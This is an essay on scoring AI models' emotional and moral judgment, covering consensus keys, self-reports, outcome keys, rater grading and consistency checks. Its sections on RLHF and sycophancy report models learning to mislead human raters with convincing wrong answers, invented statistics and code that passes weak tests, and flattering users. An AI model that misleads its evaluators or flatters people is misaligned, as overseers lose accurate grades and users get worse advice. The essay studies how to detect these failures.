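That is a demanding condition. Mayer and colleagues object that not everybody will accept one theory as the best, and that even good psychological theories fit the evidence imperfectly, so some answers will be wrong. The GECo Regulation test may contain one such answer. Its key classifies self-blame as an unhelpful way of coping, which is reasonable as a general rule. In the item about the boss who complains of neglected projects, one option is to think that you should have been better organised. If you really were disorganised, this might be the most useful thought on the list, but a test-taker who chooses it loses at least half the credit.

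An error in a theory also tends to affect many items. Raters may misjudge a single smile, but if a theory undervalues self-blame, a key based on it will score self-blame too low throughout the test, and adding items won't correct the error. A developer could key the test to two rival theories and report both scores. The items on which the theories disagree are then good candidates for one of the more expensive methods below.

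### Asking the person who had the feeling

In the 1990s Mayer and others tried target scoring, in which test-takers judge what a particular person felt and are scored against that person's own account. They later dropped it because such accounts can't answer some questions about emotion, such as which emotions combine to make contempt, and because some people react in unusual ways, which makes their reports a poor answer key.

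The objection about coverage is right. Whether the one about unusual people holds depends on what the test is for. An item about a man who feels cheerful at funerals only adds noise to a test of general knowledge of emotions, but it is one of the best items for testing how well somebody reads the person in front of them.

Research on empathic accuracy still uses the idea. *Empathy and Interest Towards an Autistic Person* describes the usual procedure. A person tells a true story from their life on video and rates how they felt while telling it. Viewers rate how they think the person felt, and the score is how closely the two sets of ratings match. Many studies collect the ratings moment by moment.

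In an invented example, a man tells a funny story about his late father, laughing harder as it goes on but feeling worse. His feelings are rated from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good) at five points in the story.

| | Start | | | | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| His own ratings | 6 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Average of most viewers | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| One perceptive viewer | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The perceptive viewer's ratings correlate at 0.92 with the man's own and at −0.73 with the average viewer's, so the same answers score very well or very badly depending on which of the two is used as the answer key.

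The man's ratings have some random error too. If he watched the video again a week later and his new ratings correlated at 0.8 with the old ones, the noise ceiling would be √0.8, or about 0.89. He could also be wrong in the same way both times, for example if he is unwilling to admit that he was sad. The method takes more work than a theory key, since every item needs a willing speaker, and a test needs many speakers to measure more than how well somebody reads one man. The speakers should also vary, because earlier researchers mostly filmed people with no disability or health condition, and high scores on their videos may not carry over to, say, autistic speakers.

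Language models have done well against people on this kind of test. In *Reading between the lines*, Oded, Rubin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4, Claude and Gemini transcripts of videos in which people told emotional stories about their own lives. The models judged the speakers' feelings at least as accurately as 127 students did, even though some of the students had watched the videos. This is better evidence of skill than a high score against a consensus key, because copying the majority's mistakes would have lowered the models' scores. It is probably weak evidence of how well they would judge people who hide their feelings, though, because somebody who agrees to tell an emotional story on camera will usually put much of the emotion into words.

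In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 people to label 729 of their own social media posts with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". They then had other people and five language models label the same posts. The F1 score in the last column combines the other two scores.

| Who labelled the posts | Share of the author's emotions found | Share of chosen emotions that were right | F1 |
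|---|---|---|---|
| People of the author's age group, sex and race | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| People who differed on at least two of these | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The models outperformed the similar people only by finding more of the emotions. Part of this advantage probably comes from the voting. Li and colleagues combined up to three people's labels by majority, and with 28 labels available, three people can easily pick three different ones, leaving no majority. The models agreed with each other more, so their vote kept more labels.

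None of these scores is high, perhaps partly because of the answer key. Li and colleagues asked authors which emotions their posts *expressed*, which isn't quite the same as asking what they felt. Some authors chose "neutral" for posts full of feeling, and a few labels looked careless. One author introduced a new pet dove in two short sentences and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism, though no reader could be expected to infer the optimism.

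A test-taker scored against self-reports can therefore lose marks for not knowing things that the material doesn't contain. Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem on a large scale in *Seeing Is Not Knowing*. Eighty adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts and behaviour donated their private Instagram messages, about 2.4 million in all, and filled in eight questionnaires. Ten language models then predicted their answers from the messages. The correlations below come from the better of two ways of searching the messages.

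| What the questionnaire asked about | Correlation of predictions with answers |
|---|---|
| Talking about mental health online | 0.38 |
| Online discrimination | 0.31 |
| Bad experiences with peers on social media | 0.27 |
| Sleep disturbed by social media | 0.05 |
| Belonging | 0.05 |
| Comparing oneself with others | −0.14 |
| Social support | −0.22 |
| Problematic internet use | −0.23 |

The models had modest success with things that happen in messages and none with how the adolescents experienced their lives. With about 80 people, even −0.23 could differ from zero by chance. The models often inferred from friends' supportive messages that the adolescent felt supported, when the adolescent had reported otherwise. Ding and colleagues tested only models that could run locally, to protect privacy, and had no human readers for comparison. A close friend might have done better with the same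 messages, or the messages may not have contained the answer. An evaluator who uses self-reports should always have some people judge the same material, because otherwise a low score can't be interpreted.

Small prediction errors can also be misleading here. On the questionnaire about comparing oneself with others, the models' predicted scores were off by an average of 17% of the scale's range, but the models gave everybody similar scores and tended slightly to rank higher-scoring people below lower-scoring ones.

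Two other results suggest that models have mainly learned how feelings look to observers. *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* found that GPT-4 agreed much better with people's judgments of others' emotions in typical situations than with their reports of their own emotions in unusual ones. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested emotion-recognition models against people's self-reports after training them on observers' labels. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored about 0 for how energised people felt and about 0.3 for how pleasant the feeling was. The pleasantness score rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when speakers were talking about something personally important. This fits the strong results of Oded and colleagues, whose speakers told stories from their own lives.

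Averaged self-reports are easier to predict than individual ones. In *GPT-4 accurately predicts human emotions at phenomenological and neural levels*, 519 people reported their own feelings about videos and images, and GPT-4 predicted the reports with high accuracy. Knowing how people generally react is useful, but averaging removes most of the unusual reactions that make self-reports a hard test.

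### Recorded facts and later results

A smile is posed if a researcher asked for it, no matter how many viewers it fools. An answer key based on records of how each item was made can give full credit to the one viewer in ten who recognizes a pose, and it has almost no random error. But somebody has to stage or record every item, and most of emotional life leaves no record.

People can also read too much into the record. NimStim, a widely used set of photographs of actors posing emotions, labels each photograph with the emotion the actor was told to show. According to eMHIC's *Can AI Read Human Emotions?*, GPT-4o matched 86% of the labels, Gemini 2.0 Experimental 84% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74%. The models often answered "surprise" for photographs labeled "fear". They may have misread the faces, or some actors may have produced a fear that looks like surprise. The labels can't be used to tell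 these explanations apart because they record only the instruction.

For questions about what to do, the corresponding record is how things turned out. Developers of situational judgment tests call this empirical keying:

1. A large group of employees takes the test.
2. Some time later, the developer collects a measure of how each of them is doing, such as sales or a supervisor's rating.
3. For each response to each item, the developer calculates how well the people who chose it did on average. Responses chosen by successful people earn points.
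4. The developer checks the key on a second group, because with 12 situations and four responses each, two or three of the 48 responses will look significantly good or bad by luck alone.

Step 3 needs a lot of people. Suppose 500 employees take the test, and on one item 300 choose the popular response and 50 choose a rare one. The 50 later do better by a fifth of a standard deviation. The standard error of the difference is √(1/300 + 1/50), or 0.15, so the difference could easily be luck. With 5,000 employees, the standard error would be 0.05 and the difference would be clear. Rare responses are the hardest to key, but they are where a test-taker with unusual insight would differ from everyone else.

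Even whole situational judgment tests predict job performance only modestly. In 2007 Michael McDaniel and colleagues pooled 118 correlations between test scores and job performance, and found an average of 0.20, or 0.26 after correcting for unreliable measures of performance. At 0.20, test scores account for about 4% of the differences in people's performance, and a single item accounts for much less.

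Perhaps for this reason, the extra effort often isn't worthwhile. HumRRO, an American organisation that develops personnel tests, advises that empirical keys and keys based on judgment have similar reliability and validity. For keys based on judgment, it recommends 10 to 12 raters with varied perspectives. This is sensible advice for choosing among job applicants, who mostly differ in how often they pick the ordinary good answers. But the two kinds of key might still disagree about a test-taker who regularly picks other answers.

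Outcomes can also be used to choose between existing keys, which takes less data. Martin-Raugh, Kochert and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Expertise in Scoring Situational Judgment Tests*, made three keys for a test of cross-cultural competence, one from online novices, one from people doing the job and one from highly experienced specialists. They followed 350 people for a year to see which key's scores best predicted how they did. The specialists' key predicted this best, though Martin-Raugh and colleagues say only that the results give "some support" to using it. If the three keys are as alike as those that Brown and colleagues compared, any such advantage must come from fairly small differences between them. Brown and colleagues' crowd and expert keys correlated between 0.88 and 0.94 on three tests, for medicine, communication and the military. A few hundred people can be enough to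 compare keys this way, because the comparison involves three total scores rather than 48 separate responses.

Empirical keys show that people who choose a response do well, but they don't show that the response works, and more data won't fix this. For example, experienced employees might prefer a private word with an angry supervisor, and do well because they are experienced. This hardly matters when testing human applicants, since the answer still helps to identify experienced people. But an AI model can choose the same response without the experience that made it a good sign. To find out whether the response works, researchers have to try it and its alternatives on comparable people, preferably assigned at random.

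### One workplace scenario, keyed four ways

Bergman, Drasgow and colleagues (2006), in *Scoring situational judgment tests*, built 11 scoring keys for a single video-based test to show how to compare keys. An item from the GECo Management test, shortened here, shows why the choice of key matters. A colleague you like tells you that he has lost his job and that you will be taking over his projects. He starts to cry. You have a meeting in ten minutes. What do you do?

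(a) Listen until he is a little calmer, even if it makes you late.
(b) Cancel the meeting, take him for a coffee and ask how you can help.
(c) Say you are sorry, but the meeting matters, and you may find time later in the week.
(d) Take him along to the meeting with your supervisor, to plan the handover.
(e) Cancel the meeting and offer to start on the handover with him now.

The keys in the table are invented, including the one from theory, which needn't match the GECo's own.

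| Source of the key | Best response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Panel with research | (b) | Studies of comforting favour acknowledging the feeling before solving the problem |
| Conflict management theory | (a) | Both people's needs matter and time is short, which calls for a compromise |
| The colleague himself | (e) | He was ashamed of crying at work and wanted something practical to do |
| Later results | (c) | Employees who chose it got better ratings from their supervisors a year later |

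Most people would probably choose (b) as well. A test-taker who notices that the colleague keeps wiping his eyes and glancing at the door might choose (e), but only the colleague's own key would give credit for it. Even that key could be wrong, because the colleague experienced only one of the five responses. He knows that he felt ashamed, but he can only predict, like anyone else, how the other four would have affected him.

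The keys disagree mainly because the item doesn't specify what the response is supposed to achieve. If the question were what would make the colleague feel better by the evening, the panel's answer and the theory's answer would both be predictions about him, and a developer could test them by trying (a), (b) and (e) with people in his position and asking each of them that evening how they felt. The supervisors' ratings would then be irrelevant, and the careers of the people who chose (c) would not be enough to justify it.

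## Using people's ratings of the model's own answers

A test-taker who would have taken the crying colleague somewhere private and sent a message to postpone the meeting can't say so on a multiple-choice test, whichever key the developer uses. If test-takers write their own replies and raters grade them, that restriction disappears, and there is no fixed top score either. When raters compare two replies and choose the better one, a stronger reply can always beat the current winner. (A five-point scale does have a top mark, but the developer can switch to comparisons once too many replies reach it.)

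Grades are still limited by what raters notice and what they like. Suppose one of two replies to a grieving man recommends a helpline that closed last year. Raters who don't know that will vote as if the line were open, and they may prefer a reply just because it is longer. Most studies in this area measure only which reply raters prefer, which may not be the better one.

### Replies to people in distress

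*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared GPT-4's replies with those of people chosen for being good at comforting others. The researchers wrote ten short first-person accounts, five about happy experiences and five about painful ones. In two of the four experiments, the human replies came from the best five of ten online writers. In the other two, they came from five volunteers trained to answer calls to a Toronto crisis line. Raters saw one human reply and one GPT-4 reply to each account, scored both for compassion from 1 to 5, and picked the better one.

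The first experiment with the crisis volunteers had 247 raters. GPT-4's replies averaged 4.08 for compassion, and the volunteers' replies averaged 3.47. Raters who didn't know who wrote each reply chose GPT-4's 74% of the time. The model's lead was larger for painful experiences than for happy ones.

Other raters in the same experiment saw labels saying which reply came from the AI. They chose GPT-4's reply 62% of the time, and its lead in compassion was 0.38 points, compared with 0.83 among raters without labels. The texts were the same, so a good part of the rating depended on what raters believed about the author. It isn't clear which group was biased. The raters who saw labels may have been prejudiced against machines, or those without labels may have given GPT-4 credit for caring.

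Ovsyannikova and colleagues also found that the crisis volunteers did no better than the selected online writers, but the ratings can't show why. Training may add little to a short written message, especially for people who normally work by phone and can ask questions. Or it may add something that lay raters don't notice, such as care about what not to promise.

None of the raters had lived through the experience they were reading about. Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the recipients rated the replies themselves. AI replies made them feel more heard than human replies did, but the two did equally well when accurately labeled as AI or human. The safest summary is that onlookers found GPT-4's short messages more compassionate than those of five trained volunteers. To find out whether the messages helped, researchers would have to ask the recipients, preferably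 a day or two later.

### Moral explanations and an ethicist's column

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 American adults ten pairs of passages explaining why an action was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair, and the other was the best of those written by 68 philosophy undergraduates. Before learning that a computer was involved, participants compared the passages on ten qualities, including intelligence and trustworthiness. The typical participant rated GPT-4's passage as more intelligent in three more pairs than they did the student's. GPT-4 also led on rationality, fairness, virtue and trustworthiness, but not on compassion.

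Participants then guessed which passage the computer had written, and between 58% and 82% got it right, depending on the pair. About 70% of them mentioned word choice, and a similar share mentioned length. GPT-4's passages were about a quarter longer, at 405 characters against 324. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in the same journal, attributes the preference to style.

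One of the pairs suggests why style could matter so much. In this pair, a man robs a passerby at gunpoint to get money for drugs. The student says the robber hurt an innocent man, and GPT-4 calls the act a "violation of the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy". Both say it is wrong, as nearly everybody would. Raters can hardly reward better moral judgment when both answers reach the same verdict, so they compare how well each one explains it.

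Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) used harder questions and a stronger opponent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The raters judged GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language, which could explain part of its lead but not all.

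In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the psychologist Gary Marcus objected that a rater who reads quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah reached after long thought. This is a good reason not to assume that an answer is more correct because raters said so, but the objection would be stronger with evidence that careful or expert readers prefer Appiah's answers.

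Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared GPT-4's advice with Appiah's on 20 dilemmas published after the model's release. They showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would copy his style. Raters who didn't know who had written each piece of advice chose between them as follows.

| Raters | Chose GPT-4's advice |
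|---|---|
| People recruited online | 59.6% |
| MBA students | 51.3% |
| Academics and clergy with expertise in ethics | 55.5% |

The experts didn't prefer Appiah, which counts somewhat against Marcus. But only 11 of them made these comparisons, so their true rate of choosing GPT-4 could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 75%. When Meincke and colleagues repeated the blind comparison with 212 new lay raters, 53.7% of choices went to GPT-4, compared with 46.8% when the authors were named. With the style matched, raters choose the model and the columnist about equally often, and naming them is enough to change which one is chosen more.

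Matching Appiah in readers' opinion is still an achievement, since his column is popular and carefully written, but it doesn't establish that the model's advice was equally sound. Jonathan Haidt's readers and Peter Singer's might disagree about what sound advice is. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* quotes a researcher, Maier, who found that models favour inaction more strongly than people do and warns against inferring soundness from high ratings.

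### When approval rises and accuracy doesn't

Nobody can look up the right answer to a moral dilemma, so the clearest evidence that people's approval of an answer can fail to match its quality comes from questions with known answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

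Wen and colleagues compared small models before and after such training. In one task, the model answered a two-option question about a long story and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other, it wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to test it. The raters' approval rose in both tasks, while accuracy hardly changed. The last two columns cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

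| Task | What the training rewarded | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Predicted ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models' wrong answers were more convincing. Some arguments contained invented statistics, and some programs passed every test the students wrote but failed the full set of tests. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and still made more mistakes judging them.

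Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge what this shows about ordinary training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They examined the code and found that during training the chatbot was given only about the first tenth of a typical story, and the reward model was given none of it. In most cases the chatbot couldn't have known the right answer and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so training could improve little except how convincing the answers sounded. When they reran one of the three set-ups with full stories, a newer model and room for it to reason, accuracy rose along with the predicted ratings. Wen and colleagues replied that cutting texts short is common, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters with no time to check.

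The critique is convincing about RLHF in general. It is weaker against the result that matters for grading, because the human raters did have the story, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human ratings. Whatever led the trained models to write as they did, raters approved far more of their wrong answers. An evaluator with only the approval figures would have concluded that the models had improved.

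### Flattering replies

Raters who are also users have a further reason to approve of a bad answer if it flatters them. AI researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's habit of agreeing with users or flattering them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or didn't. People who got the flattering version rated its replies about 9% higher in quality. They were also more convinced that they were in the right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. The final version of the paper, published in *Science* in 2026, reports three experiments with 2,405 people.

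Whether the flattering replies were worse depends on who was at fault, and in people's own conflicts Cheng and colleagues couldn't know. They covered this with a second experiment, which used stories from a Reddit forum whose members had voted that the writer was in the wrong. The ratings and the effects went the same way. (The forum's verdict is a consensus key too, but these were clear majorities about other people's quarrels, from voters with nothing to gain.)

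Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, varied the instructions given to one model, GPT-5.4-mini. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the version with no special instructions 59.6%, and the most flattering version 8.7%. Nearly 400 people then discussed politics with one of the versions or got its feedback on emails they had written. They rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. The finished emails, graded by another model, didn't differ significantly in quality. The users' ratings may have been reasonable, since being contradicted is less pleasant, but their satisfaction shouldn't be read as a measure of accuracy.

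More flattery doesn't always earn more approval. Naveed and Fain's flattering versions did no better with users than the one without instructions. In Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 1,500 people made choices about investments, donations and the like, and those who consulted a model with extra flattery found it less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. The standard model was already fairly sycophantic, so Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may be close to the level of sycophancy people like best. The task may also matter, because somebody choosing an investment wants to get it right, while somebody describing a quarrel may partly want to hear that the other person was at fault.

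People's reasons for a preference also help show what it measures. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that theirs gave the most useful advice.

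People can recognise flattery when asked about it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) is a questionnaire that covers uncritical agreement, fawning and excitement. Raters using it scored chatbots designed to flatter 2.3 standard deviations higher than restrained ones. An evaluator can therefore add a few such questions to the usual ones about quality. If the replies that raters prefer on quality mostly also score high for flattery, the quality ratings may partly reflect flattery and need checking.

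### Recognising a skill you don't have

Judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Most people can't write a good joke but can recognise one, and someone who can't solve a sudoku can check a finished grid in a minute or two. Raters may likewise be able to recognise emotional or moral skill that they lack, so they could fairly grade a model that is better than all of them.

This is true of the joke because the listener's reaction is what counts, and of the sudoku because everything needed to check it is on the page. A message of comfort is like the joke if the person it was written for grades it. An answer such as "look how quickly his smile disappears" is more like the sudoku, since a rater can watch the clip again. The question of what will calm a particular colleague is like neither, because a rater can't tell from rereading the reply how she would react to it.

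It also matters whether raters have time to check. The readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment had the whole story, but three minutes isn't enough to read several thousand words and weigh an argument about them. After the model was trained on the first reward in the table, they misjudged 58.5% of its answers, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Judging answers is usually easier than writing them, but a writer who has learned what raters find convincing can make judging the harder task.

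Showing raters the reasons for both answers, as in the procedure for disputed items, can also show whether they recognise correct answers they wouldn't have reached themselves, as long as the right answer is on record. Suppose 36% of people who see only a clip realise that the smile in it is posed. If 75% of new raters choose "posed" after reading both explanations, most raters can recognise a correct answer that most of them wouldn't have reached alone, and their grades on similar items deserve some trust. If the figure stays near 36%, their grades are no more reliable than their votes.

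### Planting errors and counting the catches

Showing raters known errors is the most useful single check on a panel. The evaluator takes replies that specialists have examined without a time limit and judged sound, and inserts one error into a copy of each. For example, a reply to a widow might suggest that she talk things over with her husband, or a piece of moral advice might blame the wrong sister for a lie. Raters see these copies mixed in with ordinary replies and mark every reply they think contains a serious error. The share of planted errors they mark is their detection rate.

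Asking raters whether they would notice an error is no substitute for testing whether they do. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that people who rarely used language models were poor at telling AI-written articles from human ones but highly confident in their answers. Detecting AI writing is a different task from noticing errors, but the overconfidence could easily carry over.

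A detection rate allows an evaluator to estimate how many errors the raters missed. Let *e* be the share of replies that contain an error, *d* the detection rate, and *a* the share of sound replies that raters mark by mistake. The share they mark in total is

*f* = *ed* + (1 − *e*)*a*

and rearranging gives

*e* = (*f* − *a*) / (*d* − *a*)

In an invented example, crisis volunteers and a model each write 200 replies. Raters mark errors in 30 of the volunteers' replies and 24 of the model's, so the model seems to make fewer errors. The evaluator then plants 50 errors in each author's replies. Raters catch 30 of the planted errors in the volunteers' replies but only 20 in the model's, perhaps because the model's writing is so fluent.

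| | Volunteers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Replies marked as containing an error (*f*) | 15% | 12% |
| Planted errors caught (*d*) | 60% | 40% |
| Sound replies marked by mistake (*a*) | 5% | 5% |
| Estimated share with an error (*e*) | 18% | 20% |

The model's apparent advantage has disappeared. But the detection rate for its replies comes from only 50 planted errors. The true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 54%, which would put the model's share of faulty replies between 14% and 33%. The evaluator would need to plant a few hundred errors to tell which author makes more. Using one detection rate for both authors would have hidden this problem, because the rate can depend on who wrote the answers. In the RLHF experiment, readers and programmers rejected 53% to 70% of the wrong answers from the untrained models, but 30% to 52% of those from the trained ones.

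The estimate assumes that raters catch planted errors as often as natural ones. If the planted errors are too obvious, raters will seem better at catching errors than they are, so it is best to copy the kinds of error the model has made. An evaluator also can't plant an error that nobody on the team would recognise.

### Style, expertise and time

Matching length and style is the easiest of the other checks. Meincke and colleagues did it by giving the model an example to imitate. An evaluator can also have an editor polish the human replies without changing what they say. If the polished replies do as well as the model's, the original gap was mostly about writing. Aharoni and colleagues chose not to match length exactly because they wanted GPT-4's natural output, and they note that style and content can be hard to separate. Separating them is especially hard when the reply is meant to comfort,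 because warm wording is part of the skill. The difficulty is a weaker reason not to match style in moral advice, which can be well written and still wrong.

Comparing lay and expert raters shows whether experts discount something that lay raters reward, but it takes more experts than most studies recruit. Meincke and colleagues would have needed over 2,000 choices from each group to reliably distinguish the gap between 59.6% and 55.5% from chance, and the experts supplied about a hundred responses in the whole pilot. A smaller panel can still be useful if its members write down what they think is wrong with each reply, because even a single good objection can be checked.

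Some raters barely read what they are grading. Meincke and colleagues discarded responses given within 20 seconds of seeing a dilemma, including 46 of the 309 from MBA students. An evaluator can assign some raters to work quickly and pay others to take as long as they need. If the model's lead is smaller among the raters given more time, part of that lead came from first impressions.

Written critiques can also help raters. A specialist or a second model lists the strongest objections to each reply, and half of the raters see the list before grading. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on this kind of help hasn't tested it on the subtle, misleading errors that matter here. The planted errors can fill that gap by showing whether raters catch more of them with critiques. Some critiques should include a false objection to a sound reply, because raters who accept every criticism will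 catch more errors but also mark more good answers as bad.

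## Assessing moral judgment without an answer key

In 1738 Quakers in Pennsylvania disowned Benjamin Lay, a former sailor who had published a book calling slaveholders apostates. Many leading Quakers held slaves, and most of their free neighbours saw nothing wrong with it. On a test of moral judgment keyed to local opinion, Lay would have lost a point for saying that nobody may own another person. Twenty years later Pennsylvania's Quakers began to discipline members who bought or sold slaves, and in 1776 they forbade members to own any. Although slavery itself hadn't changed, a new key would have marked Lay's answer correct.

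(The first key would also have depended on who got a vote. Most people in South Carolina at the time were enslaved, and a poll of everybody there might well have agreed with Lay.)

Few people now doubt that Lay was right, but philosophers disagree about what made him right. What a consensus score measures depends on which account is correct.

### What a vote on a moral question measures

Moral realists think that moral truth doesn't depend on anybody's opinion. On this view, slavery was as wrong in 1738 as it is now, and the colonists' vote was only evidence about it, and poor evidence, because many voters profited from slavery and so had a reason to make the same mistake. A high score on the test shows that somebody knows what the raters believe, and anyone who correctly disagrees with them loses points, as does someone who recognizes that the convincing smile is fake.

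Other philosophers think that moral truth is whatever people would agree on after enough reflection, if they knew the facts and nobody could bully the rest. On this view, agreement does make an answer true, but a survey measures the agreement people have before they reflect. It is only a forecast of that later agreement, and Lay's answer was a better forecast of the Quakers' later view than the majority's was. A test-maker who holds this view can improve the key by giving raters time, opposing arguments and a chance to hear from the people affected, though it is hard to say when the raters have reflected enough.

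Relativists think that right and wrong depend on a community's moral code. On the simplest version, the majority in Philadelphia was right about slavery there, and Lay was mistaken. A consensus key then measures moral knowledge directly, and the noise ceiling is a real limit. Many people would reject the view because it implies that Lay was mistaken. A subtler relativist can say that a community's code includes its principles as well as its habits. Quakers already taught that people should treat others as they would want to be treated, and Lay was applying that to slaves. But then the majority's answers to a survey about slavery can be wrong by the community's own code.

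It is safest to describe a high score as agreement with the raters' moral opinions, because only the simplest form of relativism makes the result of a plain vote the right answer. An evaluator can use this description without settling what makes a moral judgment correct.

### Whether ethicists would make a better key

The philosopher Peter Singer defended the idea of moral expertise in *Moral Experts* (1972), when many philosophers thought that telling people what to do was a job for preachers. He argues in *Writings on an Ethical Life* that deciding a moral question well means gathering information, selecting what is relevant, combining it with a basic moral position and guarding against bias, which in his case might come from his desire to eat meat. Somebody who knows the concepts and arguments and has plenty of time should therefore reach a sound conclusion more often than somebody who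 doesn't.

This is a good argument for expecting ethicists to do better on average, but it doesn't settle the hard cases, where a test-maker most needs help. Two ethicists can do everything Singer asks and still reach opposite verdicts because they start from different basic positions. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2020, support was split fairly evenly between theories centred on character, duties and consequences. A panel's verdict on a hard case could easily depend on which of these its members favour.

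It is also hard to tell who the moral experts are. Engineers can be judged by whether their bridges stay up, but there is no comparable record for ethicists. *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents* distinguishes people who know more about morality from people who behave better. A test-maker writing a key needs the people who know more, and they are harder to recognise. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports that the vast majority of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries believe in moral expertise, though they differ about what it consists of and have a stake in whether it exists.

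Some evidence also suggests that training doesn't remove ordinary biases. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave philosophers and other people the same moral dilemmas in different orders. The order changed the philosophers' verdicts about as much as anyone else's, and specialists in ethics did no better. A panel of ethicists is probably still a better source than a poll, particularly if its members discuss the items, but its answer key is still based on consensus.

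Schwitzgebel and Cushman could identify order effects as a fault without knowing the right verdicts, because a moral judgment shouldn't depend on which case came first.

### Catching an error without knowing the answer

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this idea into a general method for models that may be better than the people testing them. The tester finds questions whose right answers must be related in a known way, then checks whether the model's answers are related in that way. For example, mirroring a chess position and swapping the players' colours doesn't change who is winning. Leela Chess Zero, a program far stronger than any person, occasionally gave very different evaluations of equivalent positions. Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 to decide on bail for 1,560 suspects, and then altered the criminal records.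 In 78 cases the model refused bail but granted it when the record was worse.

In a moral version, the tester changes a detail that shouldn't matter. Take this invented pair:

> A tenant moves out on Monday, and the landlord returns £200 too much of her deposit by mistake. She could use the money. May she keep it?
>
> A tenant moves out on Tuesday, and the landlord returns £200 too much of her deposit by mistake. She could use the money. May she keep it?

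A model is asked twice whether a woman may keep some money, with only the weekday changed between the questions. It answers "no" the first time and "yes" the second. The weekday can't affect whether she may keep the money, so at least one answer is wrong, but the pair doesn't show which.

Counting conflicts across many pairs gives an upper limit on accuracy without an answer key. Two conflicting answers can't both be right, so if a share *f* of the pairs conflict, at least *f*/2 of the answers are wrong. A model that contradicts itself on 20% of pairs can be right at most 90% of the time. But a model that never contradicts itself could still be wrong about everything. For example, a colonist who defended slavery in every wording would have passed as easily as Lay, who condemned it.

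(The limit assumes that each question has one right answer. Somebody asked which of two good charities to support can pick a different one each day without making a mistake, so it is better to ask whether an action is permissible than which action to choose.)

The check also depends on a moral premise about which details matter. According to an early biography, Lay kept a neighbour's son at his house for a day without telling the parents. When they came looking for the boy, Lay said they could now imagine the grief of the parents whose daughter they held in slavery. The neighbours thought it terrible to lose their own child and acceptable to keep someone else's. If the two families counted equally, one of those judgments had to be wrong, but the neighbours could avoid the contradiction by denying that the families counted equally. Testers should therefore start with details that people of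 every moral outlook agree are irrelevant, such as the day of the week.

### How consistent models are

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested a wider range of changes. They had four models from 2024 and 2025 judge who was at fault in 2,939 quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong.

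| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (three runs that didn't all match) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or a single sentence | 7.5% |
| An added cue, such as "everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| The narrator's voice, retold in neutral first or third person | 24.3% |
| The place of the instructions, moved to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | 22.5% |
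| The order of the reply, with the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |

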